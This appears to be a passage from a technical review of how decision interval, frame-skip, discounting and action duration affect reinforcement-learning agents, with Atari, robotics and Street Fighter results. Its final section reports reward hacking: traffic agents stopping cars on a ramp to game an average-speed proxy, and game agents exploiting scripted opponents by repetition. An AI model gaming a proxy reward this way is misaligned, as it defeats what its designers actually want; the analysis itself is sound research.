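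Committing to one action for many steps probably does little harm in this game. A defender told to mark an opponent for 32 steps can keep following that opponent, whereas a racing car whose steering stays fixed for 32 steps may leave the road.

### When steps become very short

At the other extreme, the agent decides so often that each choice hardly matters. Tallec and colleagues proved what this does to action values. Let $\Delta$ be the decision interval in seconds, $V_\Delta(s)$ the expected return from state $s$ under the agent's policy, and $Q_\Delta(s,a)$ the expected return if it first takes action $a$ for one interval. During that interval the agent collects a reward in proportion to $\Delta$, and the state also moves by an amount in proportion to $\Delta$. If the value changes smoothly with the state, it follows that

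$$Q_\Delta(s,a) = V_\Delta(s) + O(\Delta),$$

where $O(\Delta)$ stands for a difference that shrinks at least as fast as the interval does. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, every action in a state ends up with the same value, and the values no longer show which action is best. This happens even when the designers convert γ correctly.

Suppose a simulated car's position is worth about 100 points, and accelerating is better than braking by 6 points per second. With half-second steps, the two actions differ by 3 points. With steps of a sixtieth of a second, they differ by 0.1. A neural network that estimates each value to within 1 point will rank the actions correctly with half-second steps, but its errors can easily reverse the ranking with the shorter ones.

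The remedy, which Baird proposed in 1994 and Tallec and colleagues adapted to deep networks, is to learn the difference between actions separately and measure it per second:

$$A_\Delta(s,a) = \frac{Q_\Delta(s,a) - V_\Delta(s)}{\Delta}.$$

This rescaled advantage of accelerating over braking is 6 at both step lengths. Their algorithm, Deep Advantage Updating, uses one network to learn $V$ and another to learn $A$, and computes the action value as $V + \Delta A$. It fixes the advantage of the agent's preferred action at zero, because otherwise $V$ and $\Delta A$ could change by equal and opposite amounts without changing the total. The learning rates also have to shrink in proportion to $\Delta$. If they shrink more slowly, the networks' parameters can diverge to infinity in a very short time, and if they shrink faster, the parameters stay at their starting values.

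They compared this algorithm with two standard ones, DQN for discrete actions and DDPG for continuous ones, on five simulated control tasks. The steps ranged from 50 down to 2 milliseconds for two walking and running robots, Ant and Half-Cheetah, and from 10 down to half a millisecond for balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. They converted γ for every algorithm and gave every agent the same amount of simulated time, so an agent with 2-millisecond steps made 25 times as many decisions as one with 50-millisecond steps.

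DDPG still got worse on Ant and Half-Cheetah as the steps shrank, and its results on the pendulum became more erratic. Deep Advantage Updating kept performing reasonably well on Ant, the pendulum and a two-legged walker. It was not clearly stable across step lengths on Half-Cheetah, and its results on the cart and pole were too noisy to interpret. These results, from five runs per setting, support the theory well on some tasks but provide little support on others.

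The algorithms learn from a store of a million past decisions, which could also have hurt agents with short steps. A million decisions cover almost 14 hours of experience at 50 milliseconds per step, but only 33 minutes at 2 milliseconds. Tallec and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed-size store breaks the invariance they were aiming for.

The theorem also assumes that value changes smoothly from state to state. At the edge of a pit, value drops suddenly, so even a very short action can matter a great deal. Tallec and colleagues suggest that Half-Cheetah has similar jumps in value, because the robot can settle into several poor ways of moving, such as on its head or back.

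### Random exploration cancels out

An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn whether they work. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, replaces the preferred action with a random one at a small fraction of decisions. With very short steps, the random actions come so fast that they average out. Tallec and colleagues prove that as steps shrink toward zero, the agent follows a fixed path, as if it steadily applied a blend of its preferred action and the average random one. If Sonic prefers to run right and picks left or right at random on 10% of frames, he still runs right, but a little more slowly.

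*Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2021) uses a random walk to explain the problem. If a character moves one unit per frame and picks left or right at random at each decision, it is typically about 60 units from its starting point after one minute of choosing on every frame. The distance is 120 units at a frame-skip of 4 and about 465 at a frame-skip of 60, because it grows with the square root of the time between decisions.

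In the soccer experiment, a defender choosing actions at random prevented a goal in 10% of episodes at $d=1$ and in 15% at $d=128$. The difference is modest, but it gives the agent more of the early successes it needs to learn.

Designers can avoid the problem without lengthening the steps by using noise that persists across steps. DDPG usually adds a random signal that drifts away from zero and back over a fixed amount of clock time, so neighbouring decisions get similar noise. For discrete actions, Tallec and colleagues add such a signal to each action's estimated advantage and choose the action with the highest total.

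### Noise in policy gradients

PPO and REINFORCE estimate how much the expected return would change if the policy changed slightly (the policy gradient), rather than choosing actions by comparing their values. Short steps cause problems for these methods too, because many small random choices contribute to each reward, which makes the gradient estimate noisy.

Munos (2006), in *Policy Gradient in Continuous Time*, gives a simple example. A point makes $N$ moves of length $1/N$, each to the right with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise upwards. The reward is how far right it ends up. On average this is $\alpha$, so the true gradient with respect to $\alpha$ is exactly 1. The standard estimate multiplies the reward from one attempt by a sum over all the choices, in which each move to the right adds $1/\alpha$ and each move upwards subtracts $1/(1-\alpha)$. The average of this estimate is correct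 for every $N$, but for large $N$ its variance is close to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,N.$$

At $\alpha = 1/2$, that is about $N$. For the same task and distance, the agent has to average over about 1,700 attempts to bring the typical error down to 0.1 if each attempt contains 15 decisions, and about 6,200 if each contains 60.

Munos's solution is to estimate how the system's path responds to a change in the policy. The variance of that estimate falls to zero as the steps shrink, but the method requires information about how the reward changes with the final state, which an agent often doesn't have.

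A simpler fix works in this particular example. Most current algorithms subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, before they multiply. If the baseline here is $\alpha$, the variance stays close to 2 for large $N$. The fix works because the agent's own choices are the only source of randomness. Park and colleagues prove a more general result for environments that are themselves random. For the plain estimate without a baseline, the variance is at least

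$$\frac{T\,c}{\Delta\,\sigma^2},$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode in seconds, $c$ is a lower limit on the variance that the environment adds to the return, and $\sigma^2$ is the smallest variance in the agent's action noise. Halving the interval doubles this minimum. They argue that baselines and similar techniques are unlikely to stop the growth, because they can't remove randomness that comes from the environment.

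Some experimental evidence supports this. When Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues ran REINFORCE with a baseline on Acrobot, the variance of the gradient fell as $d$ rose, with a steep drop near $d=3$, which was also the best setting for learning. They had no explanation for the size of the drop. Gradient noise may also partly explain why Farrahi and Mahmood's PPO agents learned with 16-millisecond steps but failed with 4-millisecond ones.

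Shorter steps also make state values harder to estimate. According to *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025), as the steps shrink, random motion in the environment becomes the main source of variance in each update to the value estimate.

### Atari games

Most researchers know frame-skip from Atari games, which run at 60 frames per second. The best-known early study is *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* (Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2015). It used neuroevolution, which breeds neural networks by keeping the ones that score well, and tested skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180 frames on six games. In this paper, a skip of 0 means the agent decides on every frame.

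Agents did better with long skips in four of the six games. In Seaquest, they did best at a skip of 180, which left three seconds between decisions. The best skip was 60 in Space Invaders and Beam Rider, and 20 in Q*Bert. In Pong and Breakout, where the player has to place a paddle precisely to hit a moving ball, agents did best with no skipping. At a skip of 180, Breakout agents always scored 0.

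The long skips look less impressive when compared with other methods. The Seaquest agents averaged 2,258 points at a skip of 180, but an earlier neuroevolution method had reached 2,508 by deciding on every frame. In Space Invaders and Q*Bert, the long-skip agents did beat all the earlier results that Braylan and colleagues list. Long skips can also help in Space Invaders because the game doesn't draw its lasers on every frame. The flicker won't confuse an agent that commits to long actions only when it can see the lasers.

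Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016), in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, write that agents do disastrously on Breakout at high frame-skips such as 30, and they credit this finding to Braylan and colleagues. Neither team reports a Breakout result at 30. Braylan and colleagues tested 20 and 60 but nothing in between, and Sygnowski and Michalewski tested only 4 and 8. Failure at 30 is plausible, since half a second is a long time to hold a paddle in one direction, but it is inferred from the other settings.

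Their own experiments used DQN agents that read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. The scores below come from the best point in each training run.

| Game and network | Frame-skip 4 | Frame-skip 8 | Frame-skip 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, two hidden layers | 99.6 | 82.9 | not tested |
| Breakout, four hidden layers | 178.0 | 102.6 | not tested |
| Seaquest, two hidden layers | 1,360 | 2,064 | 2,093 |
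| Seaquest, four hidden layers | 2,680 | 2,284 | 2,044 |

In Seaquest, longer skips helped the smaller network and hurt the larger one. This fits the theory that longer steps are most useful when the estimates are poor. But scores varied a lot during training, so a run's best score is an unreliable measure. The table is better evidence that the best frame-skip depends on the learner as well as the game.

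### Where matters stand

A frame-skip of 4 is still the usual choice for Atari. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses it, and *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026) traces its popularity to the original DQN work. The setting is also easy to get wrong. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), the game interface and a second piece of software each applied a frame-skip of 4, so the agents decided only every 16 frames. The paper discloses this and uses the same setting for all its Atari runs, but the scores aren't directly comparable with those from a frame-skip of 4.

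*Physical Atari* (2026) has robots play the games in real time, with the agent choosing a new action every two frames. It sets γ to 0.99 per frame, so changing the frame-skip wouldn't change the agent's horizon in seconds.

The clearest recent comparison comes from robotics. In *Action Chunking Proximal Policy Optimization with Feedback Correction*, Hahn and Choi (2026) used 25 simulated tasks to compare ordinary PPO with a version that repeated each action four times. Repetition lowered performance overall. They then split 21 of the tasks by how much repetition had changed the score. The repeating agents reached 61% of ordinary PPO's score on the 11 sensitive tasks and 97% on the other ten. The loss in performance was therefore concentrated in about half of these tasks, but this doesn't confirm any prediction about which tasks need fast decisions, because the groups were defined by the scores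 themselves. Both versions used settings that earlier work had published for ordinary PPO, which may have put the repeating version at a disadvantage.

Hahn and Choi also separated how often the agent plans from how often it reacts, which frame-skip ties together. Their main method plans four different actions at once, and a second network adjusts each one using the latest observation. It scored 33% above ordinary PPO on the sensitive tasks and 24% above it on the others. On five tasks that allowed longer plans, they compared it with a version that had no adjustment. With plans of 16 actions, the adjusted agents still scored 1.21 times as much as PPO, while the unadjusted agents scored only 0.68 times as much. Much of the harm from long steps therefore seems to come from acting without new observations, at least in these tasks, and an agent can plan in long steps while still reacting to each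 observation.

Slower decisions hurt some controllers more than others. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compared several controllers at about 31 and 8 decisions per second. The paper's own method kept most of its performance at the slower rate, and the others lost more. *TARC* (2025) instead trains a controller to vary its decision rate within a budget.

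*Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (Blanchet, Hao and Xu, 2026) proves that learning needn't get slower when steps are very short. The paper gives an upper bound on regret, the total return an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy at the same step length. The bound doesn't get worse as steps shrink, and it grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of episodes. In one earlier bound, the main term grows with the fourth power of the number of decisions in an episode, so halving the step length makes that term 16 times as large.

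The guarantee covers only an algorithm that learns a model of a smoothly behaving system with constant random noise, and the guarantee's constants can grow exponentially with the episode's length in seconds. The agent also has to process more observations as the steps shrink. Still, the result means that the learning problems at short steps come at least partly from the algorithms and aren't an unavoidable consequence of deciding often.

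### Three effects of one setting

When someone changes the frame-skip and the score changes, there are three possible causes.

Changing the frame-skip may change which available policy is best by the proxy reward, though that policy isn't necessarily best by the true reward. In a fully observed task, an agent that decides on every frame can always do at least as well as one with a longer frame-skip, because it can repeat actions whenever that is best. The same holds for the shorter of any two frame-skips where one divides the other, such as 2 and 4, but not for 3 and 4. For example, if a jump works only when the agent holds the button for exactly four frames, an agent with a frame-skip of 4 can make the jump but one with a frame-skip of 3 can't.

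Changing the frame-skip may change the policy an agent learns, even if the best possible policy stays the same. Whether it does depends on the algorithm, the network and the amount of training. In the grid of pits, the effects on the best policy and on learning went in opposite directions, and Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues could separate them because they had computed the best possible return. That is rarely practical in a large game, so a low score at a long frame-skip could mean either that no good policy exists or that the agent failed to find one. Breakout at a skip of 180 is an unusually clear example of the first, because a player who can move the paddle only every three seconds is unlikely to hit the ball.

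The third possibility is that the objective changed because γ stayed the same per decision. The grid, Acrobot and soccer comparisons of frame-skip avoid this by converting γ or using no discount. Braylan and colleagues selected networks by their game scores, so they had no discount to convert. But Sygnowski and Michalewski do not report changing γ when they raised the frame-skip from 4 to 30. If γ stayed fixed, their agents' horizon became 7.5 times as long in seconds, and the smaller network's gain in Seaquest could have come from looking further ahead rather than from deciding less often.

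## Actions that last for varying lengths of time

A fixed frame-skip gives every action the same length, so converting γ once is enough to keep the agent's horizon steady. If an agent can hold one button for 4 frames and another for 32, the right discount depends on how long the chosen action lasts. An agent trained with the same γ for both can make a distant reward count for more by choosing longer actions.

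### Options and fixed sequences

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced options, the standard way to describe actions of varying length. An option has an initiation set (the states in which the agent may start it), a policy that picks an action at every time step while the option runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. The paper's example is an option for opening a door. The agent can start it only where there is a door, its policy has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends once the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that always lasts one step.

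Because an option has its own policy, the agent keeps reacting while the option runs. In Sonic, an option could run right, jump whenever a pit comes into view and end at the next checkpoint. With action repetition, an agent that commits to holding right for 32 frames can't react to a pit that appears at frame 10, so Sonic falls in. A fixed action chunk is a list of actions chosen in advance, such as 20 frames of running followed by 12 of jumping. The buttons can vary within a chunk, but the agent still can't react to anything that happens after it starts. Sutton and colleagues treat such fixed sequences as a special case of options. They also show that an agent can do better by interrupting an option when a better choice comes up.

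### Discounting by duration

Suppose an option lasts $k$ steps, earns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and leaves the agent in state $s'$. The standard treatment values it at

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the return the agent expects from $s'$ onwards. If $k$ is random, the value is the average over its possible lengths.

Discounting an action that lasts $k$ steps by $\gamma^k$ keeps the discount per time step the same, as in Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues' treatment of frame-skip. Sutton and colleagues define the value of a policy over options as the value of the step-by-step behaviour it produces, so grouping steps into options does not change the value of that behaviour. If $\gamma$ is 0.94 per four-frame step, a 32-frame action covers eight steps and has a discount of $0.94^8$, or about 0.61. A bonus 960 frames away then has the same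 weight whether the agent reaches it in 240 short actions or 30 long ones.

### Discounting once per decision

*Per-Decision Option Discounting* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting options at every time step wastes much of their benefit. The outcome of an option that takes 100 steps is discounted by $\gamma^{100}$, so it may barely count, however well designed the option is.

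They imagine an agent choosing between a small reward $z$ that is $k$ steps away and a larger reward $Z$ that is $K$ steps away. It picks the larger one only if

$$\gamma^{K-k} > \frac{z}{Z}.$$

An agent with a γ of 0.95 prefers a reward of 2 to a reward of 1 only if the larger reward is at most 13 steps further away. If the smaller reward is 10 steps away and the larger is 20, the agent chooses the larger. If both distances double, it chooses the smaller, even if it has an option that leads straight to each goal.

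Harutyunyan and colleagues consider this undesirable, partly because the length of the basic time step was somewhat arbitrary. If the distances doubled only because someone divided the same walk into smaller steps, converting γ would also solve the problem. If the map really is twice as large, converting γ doesn't help, and the designers have to decide whether the agent should treat a longer walk as worse.

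Their alternative uses three discounts in place of one:

$$r_1 + \gamma_r r_2 + \dots + \gamma_r^{k-1} r_k + \gamma_d\,\gamma_p^{k}\, V(s').$$

The discount factor $\gamma_r$ applies to rewards inside the option, $\gamma_p$ discounts everything after the option once for each step the option takes, and $\gamma_d$ applies once per decision. The standard treatment sets $\gamma_r = \gamma_p = \gamma$ and $\gamma_d = 1$. With $\gamma_p = 1$ and $\gamma_d$ below 1, everything after the option loses the same share of its weight whether the option took 5 steps or 500. Setting $\gamma_p$ larger than $\gamma_r$ has been called "time dilation".

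Time dilation can also make values easier to estimate. If an option's length is random, so is $\gamma_p^k$, and an agent that has seen only a few runs will misjudge its average. Let $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ be the shortest and longest durations, $w$ a measure of how valuable the options' end states are, and $v$ the most that value can vary between the places where one option may end. With a fixed number of samples, the limit on the estimation error is proportional to

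$$\frac{(\gamma_p^{d_{\min}} - \gamma_p^{d_{\max}})\,w + \gamma_p^{d_{\min}}\,v}{1 - \gamma_d\,\gamma_p^{d_{\min}}}.$$

For options that last from 1 to 10 steps, with $w = 1$ and $v = 0$, the numerator is 0.55 at $\gamma_p = 0.9$, 0.09 at 0.99 and zero at 1. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a discount closer to 1 makes estimates noisier. The benefit shrinks if an option can end in states with very different values, because the term with $v$ grows as $\gamma_p$ rises.

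This introduces bias, meaning a gap between the new values and those obtained by discounting every step by $\gamma_r$. A particular choice of $\gamma_d$ removes the bias completely, but it has to depend on where the option starts and ends. With $\gamma_p = 1$, this choice is the average of $\gamma_r^k$ over the option's possible durations $k$, so the discount again depends on duration. An agent therefore can't ignore duration altogether and keep the original objective.

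In one experiment, Harutyunyan and colleagues placed goals worth 1 and 2 in a grid and increased the grid's size. The standard agent did worse as the grid grew, while the agent with $\gamma_p = 1$ did equally well at every size. They scored both agents with a discount of 0.99999999, so a long walk barely lowered the score. A designer who wanted quick results could reasonably prefer the standard agent's behaviour.

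In another experiment, the agent could take one large reward to the left or a series of smaller rewards to the right with a larger total. Without noise in the rewards, agents with $\gamma_p$ above $\gamma_r$ quickly learned to go right, even when $\gamma_r$ was very low. When the rewards were noisy, agents did best with a high $\gamma_p$ and a medium $\gamma_r$.

### When the agent chooses the duration

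In those experiments, the designers decided where each option would end. Discounting per decision has a further effect if the agent can choose how long its actions last. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* trains agents to play the fighting game Street Fighter II, which runs at 60 frames per second. The paper uses a γ of 0.94, and one version of the agent can hold an action for 4 to 32 frames. The paper doesn't mention adjusting γ for an action's duration.

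Suppose such an agent is certain to receive a bonus of 100 points in 960 frames, or 16 seconds. If each action lasts $d$ frames, the agent multiplies the bonus's value by $0.94^{960/d}$. With 4-frame actions, this factor is $0.94^{240}$, less than one in a million, so the bonus is worth almost nothing. With 32-frame actions, it is $0.94^{30}$, about 16%, so the bonus is worth almost 16 points. The agent gains by choosing long actions, even though the bonus arrives at the same time either way.

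If the agent is certain to lose 100 points in 960 frames, it should choose short actions. With 32-frame actions the loss counts as almost 16 points, and with 4-frame actions it hardly counts at all. In general, an outcome worth $R$ that lies $N$ frames ahead has the value $\gamma^{N/d} R$ when each action lasts $d$ frames. This value rises with $d$ when $R$ is positive and falls when $R$ is negative, so the agent does best by choosing longer actions before a gain and shorter ones before a loss.

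Rewards that arrive continuously have the same effect. If the agent earns a point per frame forever and the code adds up the points within each action, its return is $d/(1-\gamma)$, which is 67 points with 4-frame actions and 533 with 32-frame ones. If it loses a point per frame instead, short actions are better by the same margin. The agent can't block a punch in the middle of a long action, so in practice it has to weigh the lighter discount against slower reactions.

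This agent is consistent when delay is counted in decisions. Each further decision multiplies a reward's weight by 0.94, so a plan that is best now will still be best at the next decision. But the agent seems inconsistent when delay is measured in seconds, because a one-second delay reduces a reward's weight by 11% if the agent is using 32-frame actions and by 60% if it is using 4-frame actions.

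Suppose an agent that discounts rewards per action can have 5 points after 128 frames or 8 points after 256. On open ground, where 32-frame actions work, the discounted values are 3.9 and 4.9, so it waits for the 8 points. On difficult ground, where both routes need 4-frame actions, the values are 0.69 and 0.15, so it takes the 5 points. Its choice changes even though the extra wait is two seconds and the extra reward is 3 points in both places.

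### Agents that learn how long to act

This incentive makes it hard to interpret experiments in which agents choose long actions. In *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network*, Lakshminarayanan, Sharma and Ravindran (2016) let a DQN agent hold each action for either 4 or 20 frames. In Seaquest it scored 10,458, compared with 5,450 for an agent with the same size network that always used 4 frames and 1,707 for one that always used 20. It also beat the 4-frame agent in the other two games tested, Space Invaders and Alien.

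Across the three games, the agent picked the longer version for 70% to 79% of its decisions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues take this as a sign that it was making good use of long actions. However, their update rule multiplies the value of the next state by the same γ after either length, and they describe no correction for duration. Some of the preference for long actions could therefore come from their lighter discount per second. The lighter discount doesn't explain the higher scores as well, because the agent that always used 20 frames had the lightest discount per second and did much worse.

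FiGAR, the method introduced in *Learning to Repeat* (Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran, 2017), corrects for duration by discounting according to the number of time steps that have passed, as is standard for options. One network output selects the action, and another selects how many time steps to repeat it, from 1 to 30. Adding FiGAR to the learning algorithm A3C raised scores in 26 of 33 Atari games, and the agent generally chose short repetitions. This difference from the uncorrected agent is what we would expect from the incentive, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove the cause.

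FiGAR's advantage over plain A3C is also hard to measure exactly. Both agents trained for 100 million decisions, but a FiGAR decision can cover many time steps, so FiGAR probably trained on many more time steps of each game. FiGAR also can't stop an action early once it has chosen how long the action will last, which Sharma and colleagues see as a weakness in less predictable environments.

FiGAR chooses the length independently of the action. *TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) chooses the action first and then a length to suit it. The value of an action held for $j$ steps is the sum of its discounted rewards plus $\gamma^j$ times the value of the state it leads to, so the discount is again corrected for duration. The agent also learns from every shorter stretch inside a long action, so running right for seven steps gives it 28 stretches to learn from, including the full seven.

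In a small grid with a cliff, TempoRL learned about 12 times as fast as ordinary Q-learning to reach the goal every time. In the Atari game Freeway, it came close to the maximum score of 34, while ordinary DQN reached about 25. In Ms. Pac-Man, it matched DQN's final score with about a third fewer decisions.

A task in which long actions reduce the reward is the most useful test of whether an agent holds actions too long. In Pendulum, the agent has to balance a pole and overshoots if it pushes for too long. Biedenkapp and colleagues scored each agent by the reward it earned over all of training, on a scale where the ordinary algorithm got 0.92. TempoRL stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 whether the longest permitted action was 2 steps or 20. Their own version of FiGAR fell from 0.76 to 0.24 as the limit rose. Correcting the discount therefore isn't enough to make an agent choose durations well.

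*Improving planning and MBRL with temporally-extended actions* (Chatterjee and Khardon, 2025) applies actions of varying length to planning, where the agent simulates many possible futures and picks the best. Its planner chooses how long each action lasts as well as which action to take, and it corrects for the varying durations by discounting by basic time steps. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, an ordinary planner had to look at least 60 steps ahead. The new planner had to look only four decisions ahead, each lasting up to 100 steps. On five harder versions with more or steeper hills, it succeeded in every run on four and in 80% of runs on the other. The ordinary planner could solve only the first.

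Another experiment used separate discounts for the time before an action starts ($\gamma_1$) and the time since it started ($\gamma_2$). In a task where a car steers around obstacles, lowering $\gamma_2$ from 1 to 0.7 while keeping $\gamma_1$ at 0.99 raised the average number of decisions from 20 to 23, though the journey still took about 122 time steps. This is probably because the $\gamma_2$ discount restarts with each new action, so splitting a long action in two makes the later rewards count for more. A discounting scheme that counts every time step can therefore still favor actions of a particular duration, unless it counts all time steps in the same way.

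### Action chunks

Another approach keeps the length fixed and lets the agent plan a different action for each step. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, train simulated robots to choose several actions at once and carry them out without observing their surroundings in between. They multiply the value after a chunk of $h$ actions by $\gamma^h$, so the discount is correct. Even if it weren't, the agent couldn't gain by changing $h$, because $h$ is fixed.

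The robots first learned from recorded behaviour and then practised for a million steps. With chunks of five actions, they succeeded 86% of the time on 25 tasks that involved moving objects. The same method without chunks reached 63%, and the best earlier method reached 67%. With chunks, the robot arm paused less and explored more of its surroundings early in training, which probably explains much of the gain. When Li, Zhou and Levine added chunks to the best earlier method without keeping the robot close to the recorded behaviour, its success rate fell from 67% to 61%.

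On one set of tasks, researchers compared action chunks of different lengths. Chunks of 10 actions worked best. With chunks of 25, the robots learned faster at first but ended up performing worse, and with chunks of 50 they never succeeded. The researchers suspect that very long chunks either make the robot too slow to react or are too hard to learn.

*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) describes another problem with chunks, which arises even with the correct discount. Suppose a player is recorded jumping onto a moving platform. The platform is in the right place one time in ten, and the player jumps only when it is there, so "wait, then jump" always succeeds in the recordings. An agent that learns the value of the whole sequence sees the actions but not the observation that prompted the jump, so it learns that the sequence always works. If it carries out the sequence without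 checking the platform, it falls nine times out of ten.

They prove that the problem stays limited if replaying the recorded actions blindly leads to nearly the same states as in the recordings. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest mismatch between the two, as a difference in probability, for any recorded sequence. If the recordings also include the best behaviour and it meets the same condition, the loss compared with the best agent that reacts at every step is at most

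$$\frac{\varepsilon\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{2}{1-(1-2\varepsilon)\gamma^h} + \frac{1}{1-(1-\varepsilon)\gamma^h}\right].$$

With γ at 0.99, five-action chunks and a mismatch of 1%, this limit is 46 points out of a highest possible return of 100. The paper shows that some tasks come arbitrarily close to the limit, so a small mismatch can have a large effect. Its remedy is to evaluate long chunks but have the agent commit to only the first few actions before it observes again. This method still uses $\gamma^h$, and it outperformed every other method tested on six especially hard simulated tasks.

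### When does the goal stay the same?

Biedenkapp and colleagues write that adding long actions doesn't change the best policy. This is true of their method because it discounts by duration, so every behaviour keeps its original value, and it leaves single steps available, so the agent can still do everything it could do before.

A small example shows what happens when either condition fails. A robot stands in a corridor. The left end is 5 steps away and worth 10 points. To the right, a side door is 7 steps away and worth 12 points, and the right end, beyond the door, is worth nothing. The robot has two options, "walk to the left end" and "walk to the right end", and the second goes past the door without stopping. The episode ends when the robot reaches a reward, and γ is 0.94.

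| Discount applies to | Available choices | Value of left end | Value of door | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each time step | Options and single steps | 7.3 | 7.8 | Door |
| Each time step | Options only | 7.3 | Out of reach | Left end |
| Each decision | Options and single steps | 9.4 | 7.8 | Left end |

In the second row, the robot goes to the left end because none of its options takes it through the door. It still values the door more, and would go there if it had an option that stopped there. In the third row, the robot can reach the door but no longer prefers it. The left end has its own option, so the robot can get there in one decision, while reaching the door takes seven. The discount therefore reduces the door's value more.

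Someone watching the robot would see it turn left in both cases and couldn't tell whether an option was missing or a preference had changed. Both conditions concern only the best possible policy, so an agent that misjudges the value of its actions, as in the platform example, can still settle for a worse outcome even when both hold.

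## Whether finer or coarser steps lead to more exploitation of faulty rewards

An agent can exploit a faulty reward only through the actions available to it, so step length should affect which faults it exploits. Two experiments seem to show opposite effects. In a traffic simulator, agents with finer control scored lower on the true reward. In a fighting game, agents with longer steps seemed to learn a repetitive winning trick more easily. But the two experiments changed different variables, and the second may not involve reward hacking.

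### Finer accelerations in a traffic simulator

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. To test whether more capable agents exploit such faults more, they mainly varied the size of the neural network. The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases.

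In one traffic case, the designers want short commutes but reward a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the stopped cars never finished their trips.

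Pan and colleagues also tested the precision of the agent's actions in the traffic simulator. They kept the network the same size and rounded each acceleration $a$ that the agent chose to the nearest multiple of a number $\varepsilon$:

$$a_{\text{used}} = \varepsilon \cdot \text{round}(a/\varepsilon).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, for example, an acceleration of 1.3 becomes 1.5, while with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it stays at 1.3. As the accelerations became more precise, the proxy reward stayed roughly level and the true reward fell.

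Pan and colleagues motivate this test with a car that corrects its course every millisecond instead of every second. That car decides more often, but the test only rounds the size of each acceleration, so the result is not direct evidence about decision intervals. Precision and frequency can partly substitute for each other, since a car limited to accelerations of 0 and 1 can average 0.5 by alternating quickly. More frequent decisions might therefore have a similar effect to greater precision, but Pan and colleagues didn't test that.

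The result is also unusual for reward hacking because the proxy reward didn't rise. Every multiple of 0.5 is also a multiple of 0.1, so the finer agent can copy anything the coarser one does, and the best available proxy return can't fall. Perhaps many policies score about equally well on the proxy, and training with finer actions happened to settle on one that does worse on the true reward. The test covers one environment at one network size, and Pan and colleagues included it as a check on their main results about larger networks.

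### Longer steps in Street Fighter

*For How Long Should We Be Punching?* studies agents that can choose how long to hold an action, and also compares fixed frame-skips. All the agents learned to play the character Ryu with PPO, against a scripted opponent that also played Ryu. The table gives their win rates over 100 games against that opponent, and their average win rates against 11 characters they had never faced. The averages are calculated from the paper's win rates for each character, over 20 games each.

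| How the agent's frame-skip was set | Wins against training opponent | Average wins against unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 | 74% | 14% |
| Fixed at 8 | 89% | 11% |
| Fixed at 16 | 100% | 7% |
| Fixed at 60 | 100% | 10% |
| Random, 4 to 8 | 79% | 7% |
| Random, 4 to 16 | 80% | 33% |
| Chosen by the agent, 4 to 8 | 77% | 22% |
| Chosen by the agent, 4 to 16 | 83% | 25% |
| Chosen by the agent, 4 to 16 or 32 | 100% | 22% |

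The agent with a frame-skip of 60 made only one decision per second but won every game against the training opponent. Agents that could choose their own frame-skip tended to choose long ones, whatever their health or distance from the opponent, and kept repeating the same few moves. The paper concludes that the scripted opponents are vulnerable to repetition, and that long steps make repetition easier to learn because the agent has fewer decisions to explore and assign credit to.

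There is good evidence that the winning strategies were specific to one opponent. When an agent continued its training against new characters, the special move it used most changed with the opponent. An agent trained from scratch against any one of the other characters could also reach a 100% win rate against that character.

The evidence that short steps lead to more general skill is much weaker. The agent with a frame-skip of 4 won 31 of its 220 games against unseen opponents, but 17 of those wins were against one character, Ken. The agent with a frame-skip of 60 won 22, including 14 against Ken. Both transferred badly, and such a small difference could easily be chance. The best result came from random frame-skips between 4 and 16. That agent may have done better because it couldn't rely on exact timing, though this is doubtful because random frame-skips between 4 and 8 gave one of the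 worst results.

The paper's plots of repeated moves come from an agent that chose its own frame-skip. The paper does not compare how repetitive the agents were at fixed frame-skips of 4 and 60, so the link between long steps and repetition is a plausible interpretation of the win rates but was not measured.

### What else changed with the frame-skip

The long-step agent may have won more partly because its training discounted future wins less per second of play. If the agents' γ of 0.94 applied once per decision, the effective horizon was about 17 decisions, which is 1.1 seconds at a frame-skip of 4 and 16.7 seconds at a frame-skip of 60. A bonus for a win ten seconds away would then keep 54% of its weight at a frame-skip of 60 and about 0.01% at a frame-skip of 4.

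The agents may also have had different amounts of practice. Each trained for 10 million timesteps. If a timestep means one decision, as it usually does in PPO software, the agent with a frame-skip of 60 played for the equivalent of 116 days, while the agent with a frame-skip of 4 played for less than eight.

The set-up also made long steps less of a handicap than they would be for a human player, because the agents could perform each special move as a single action. Otherwise, an agent that can press new buttons only once a second would struggle to perform a move that needs several quick inputs.

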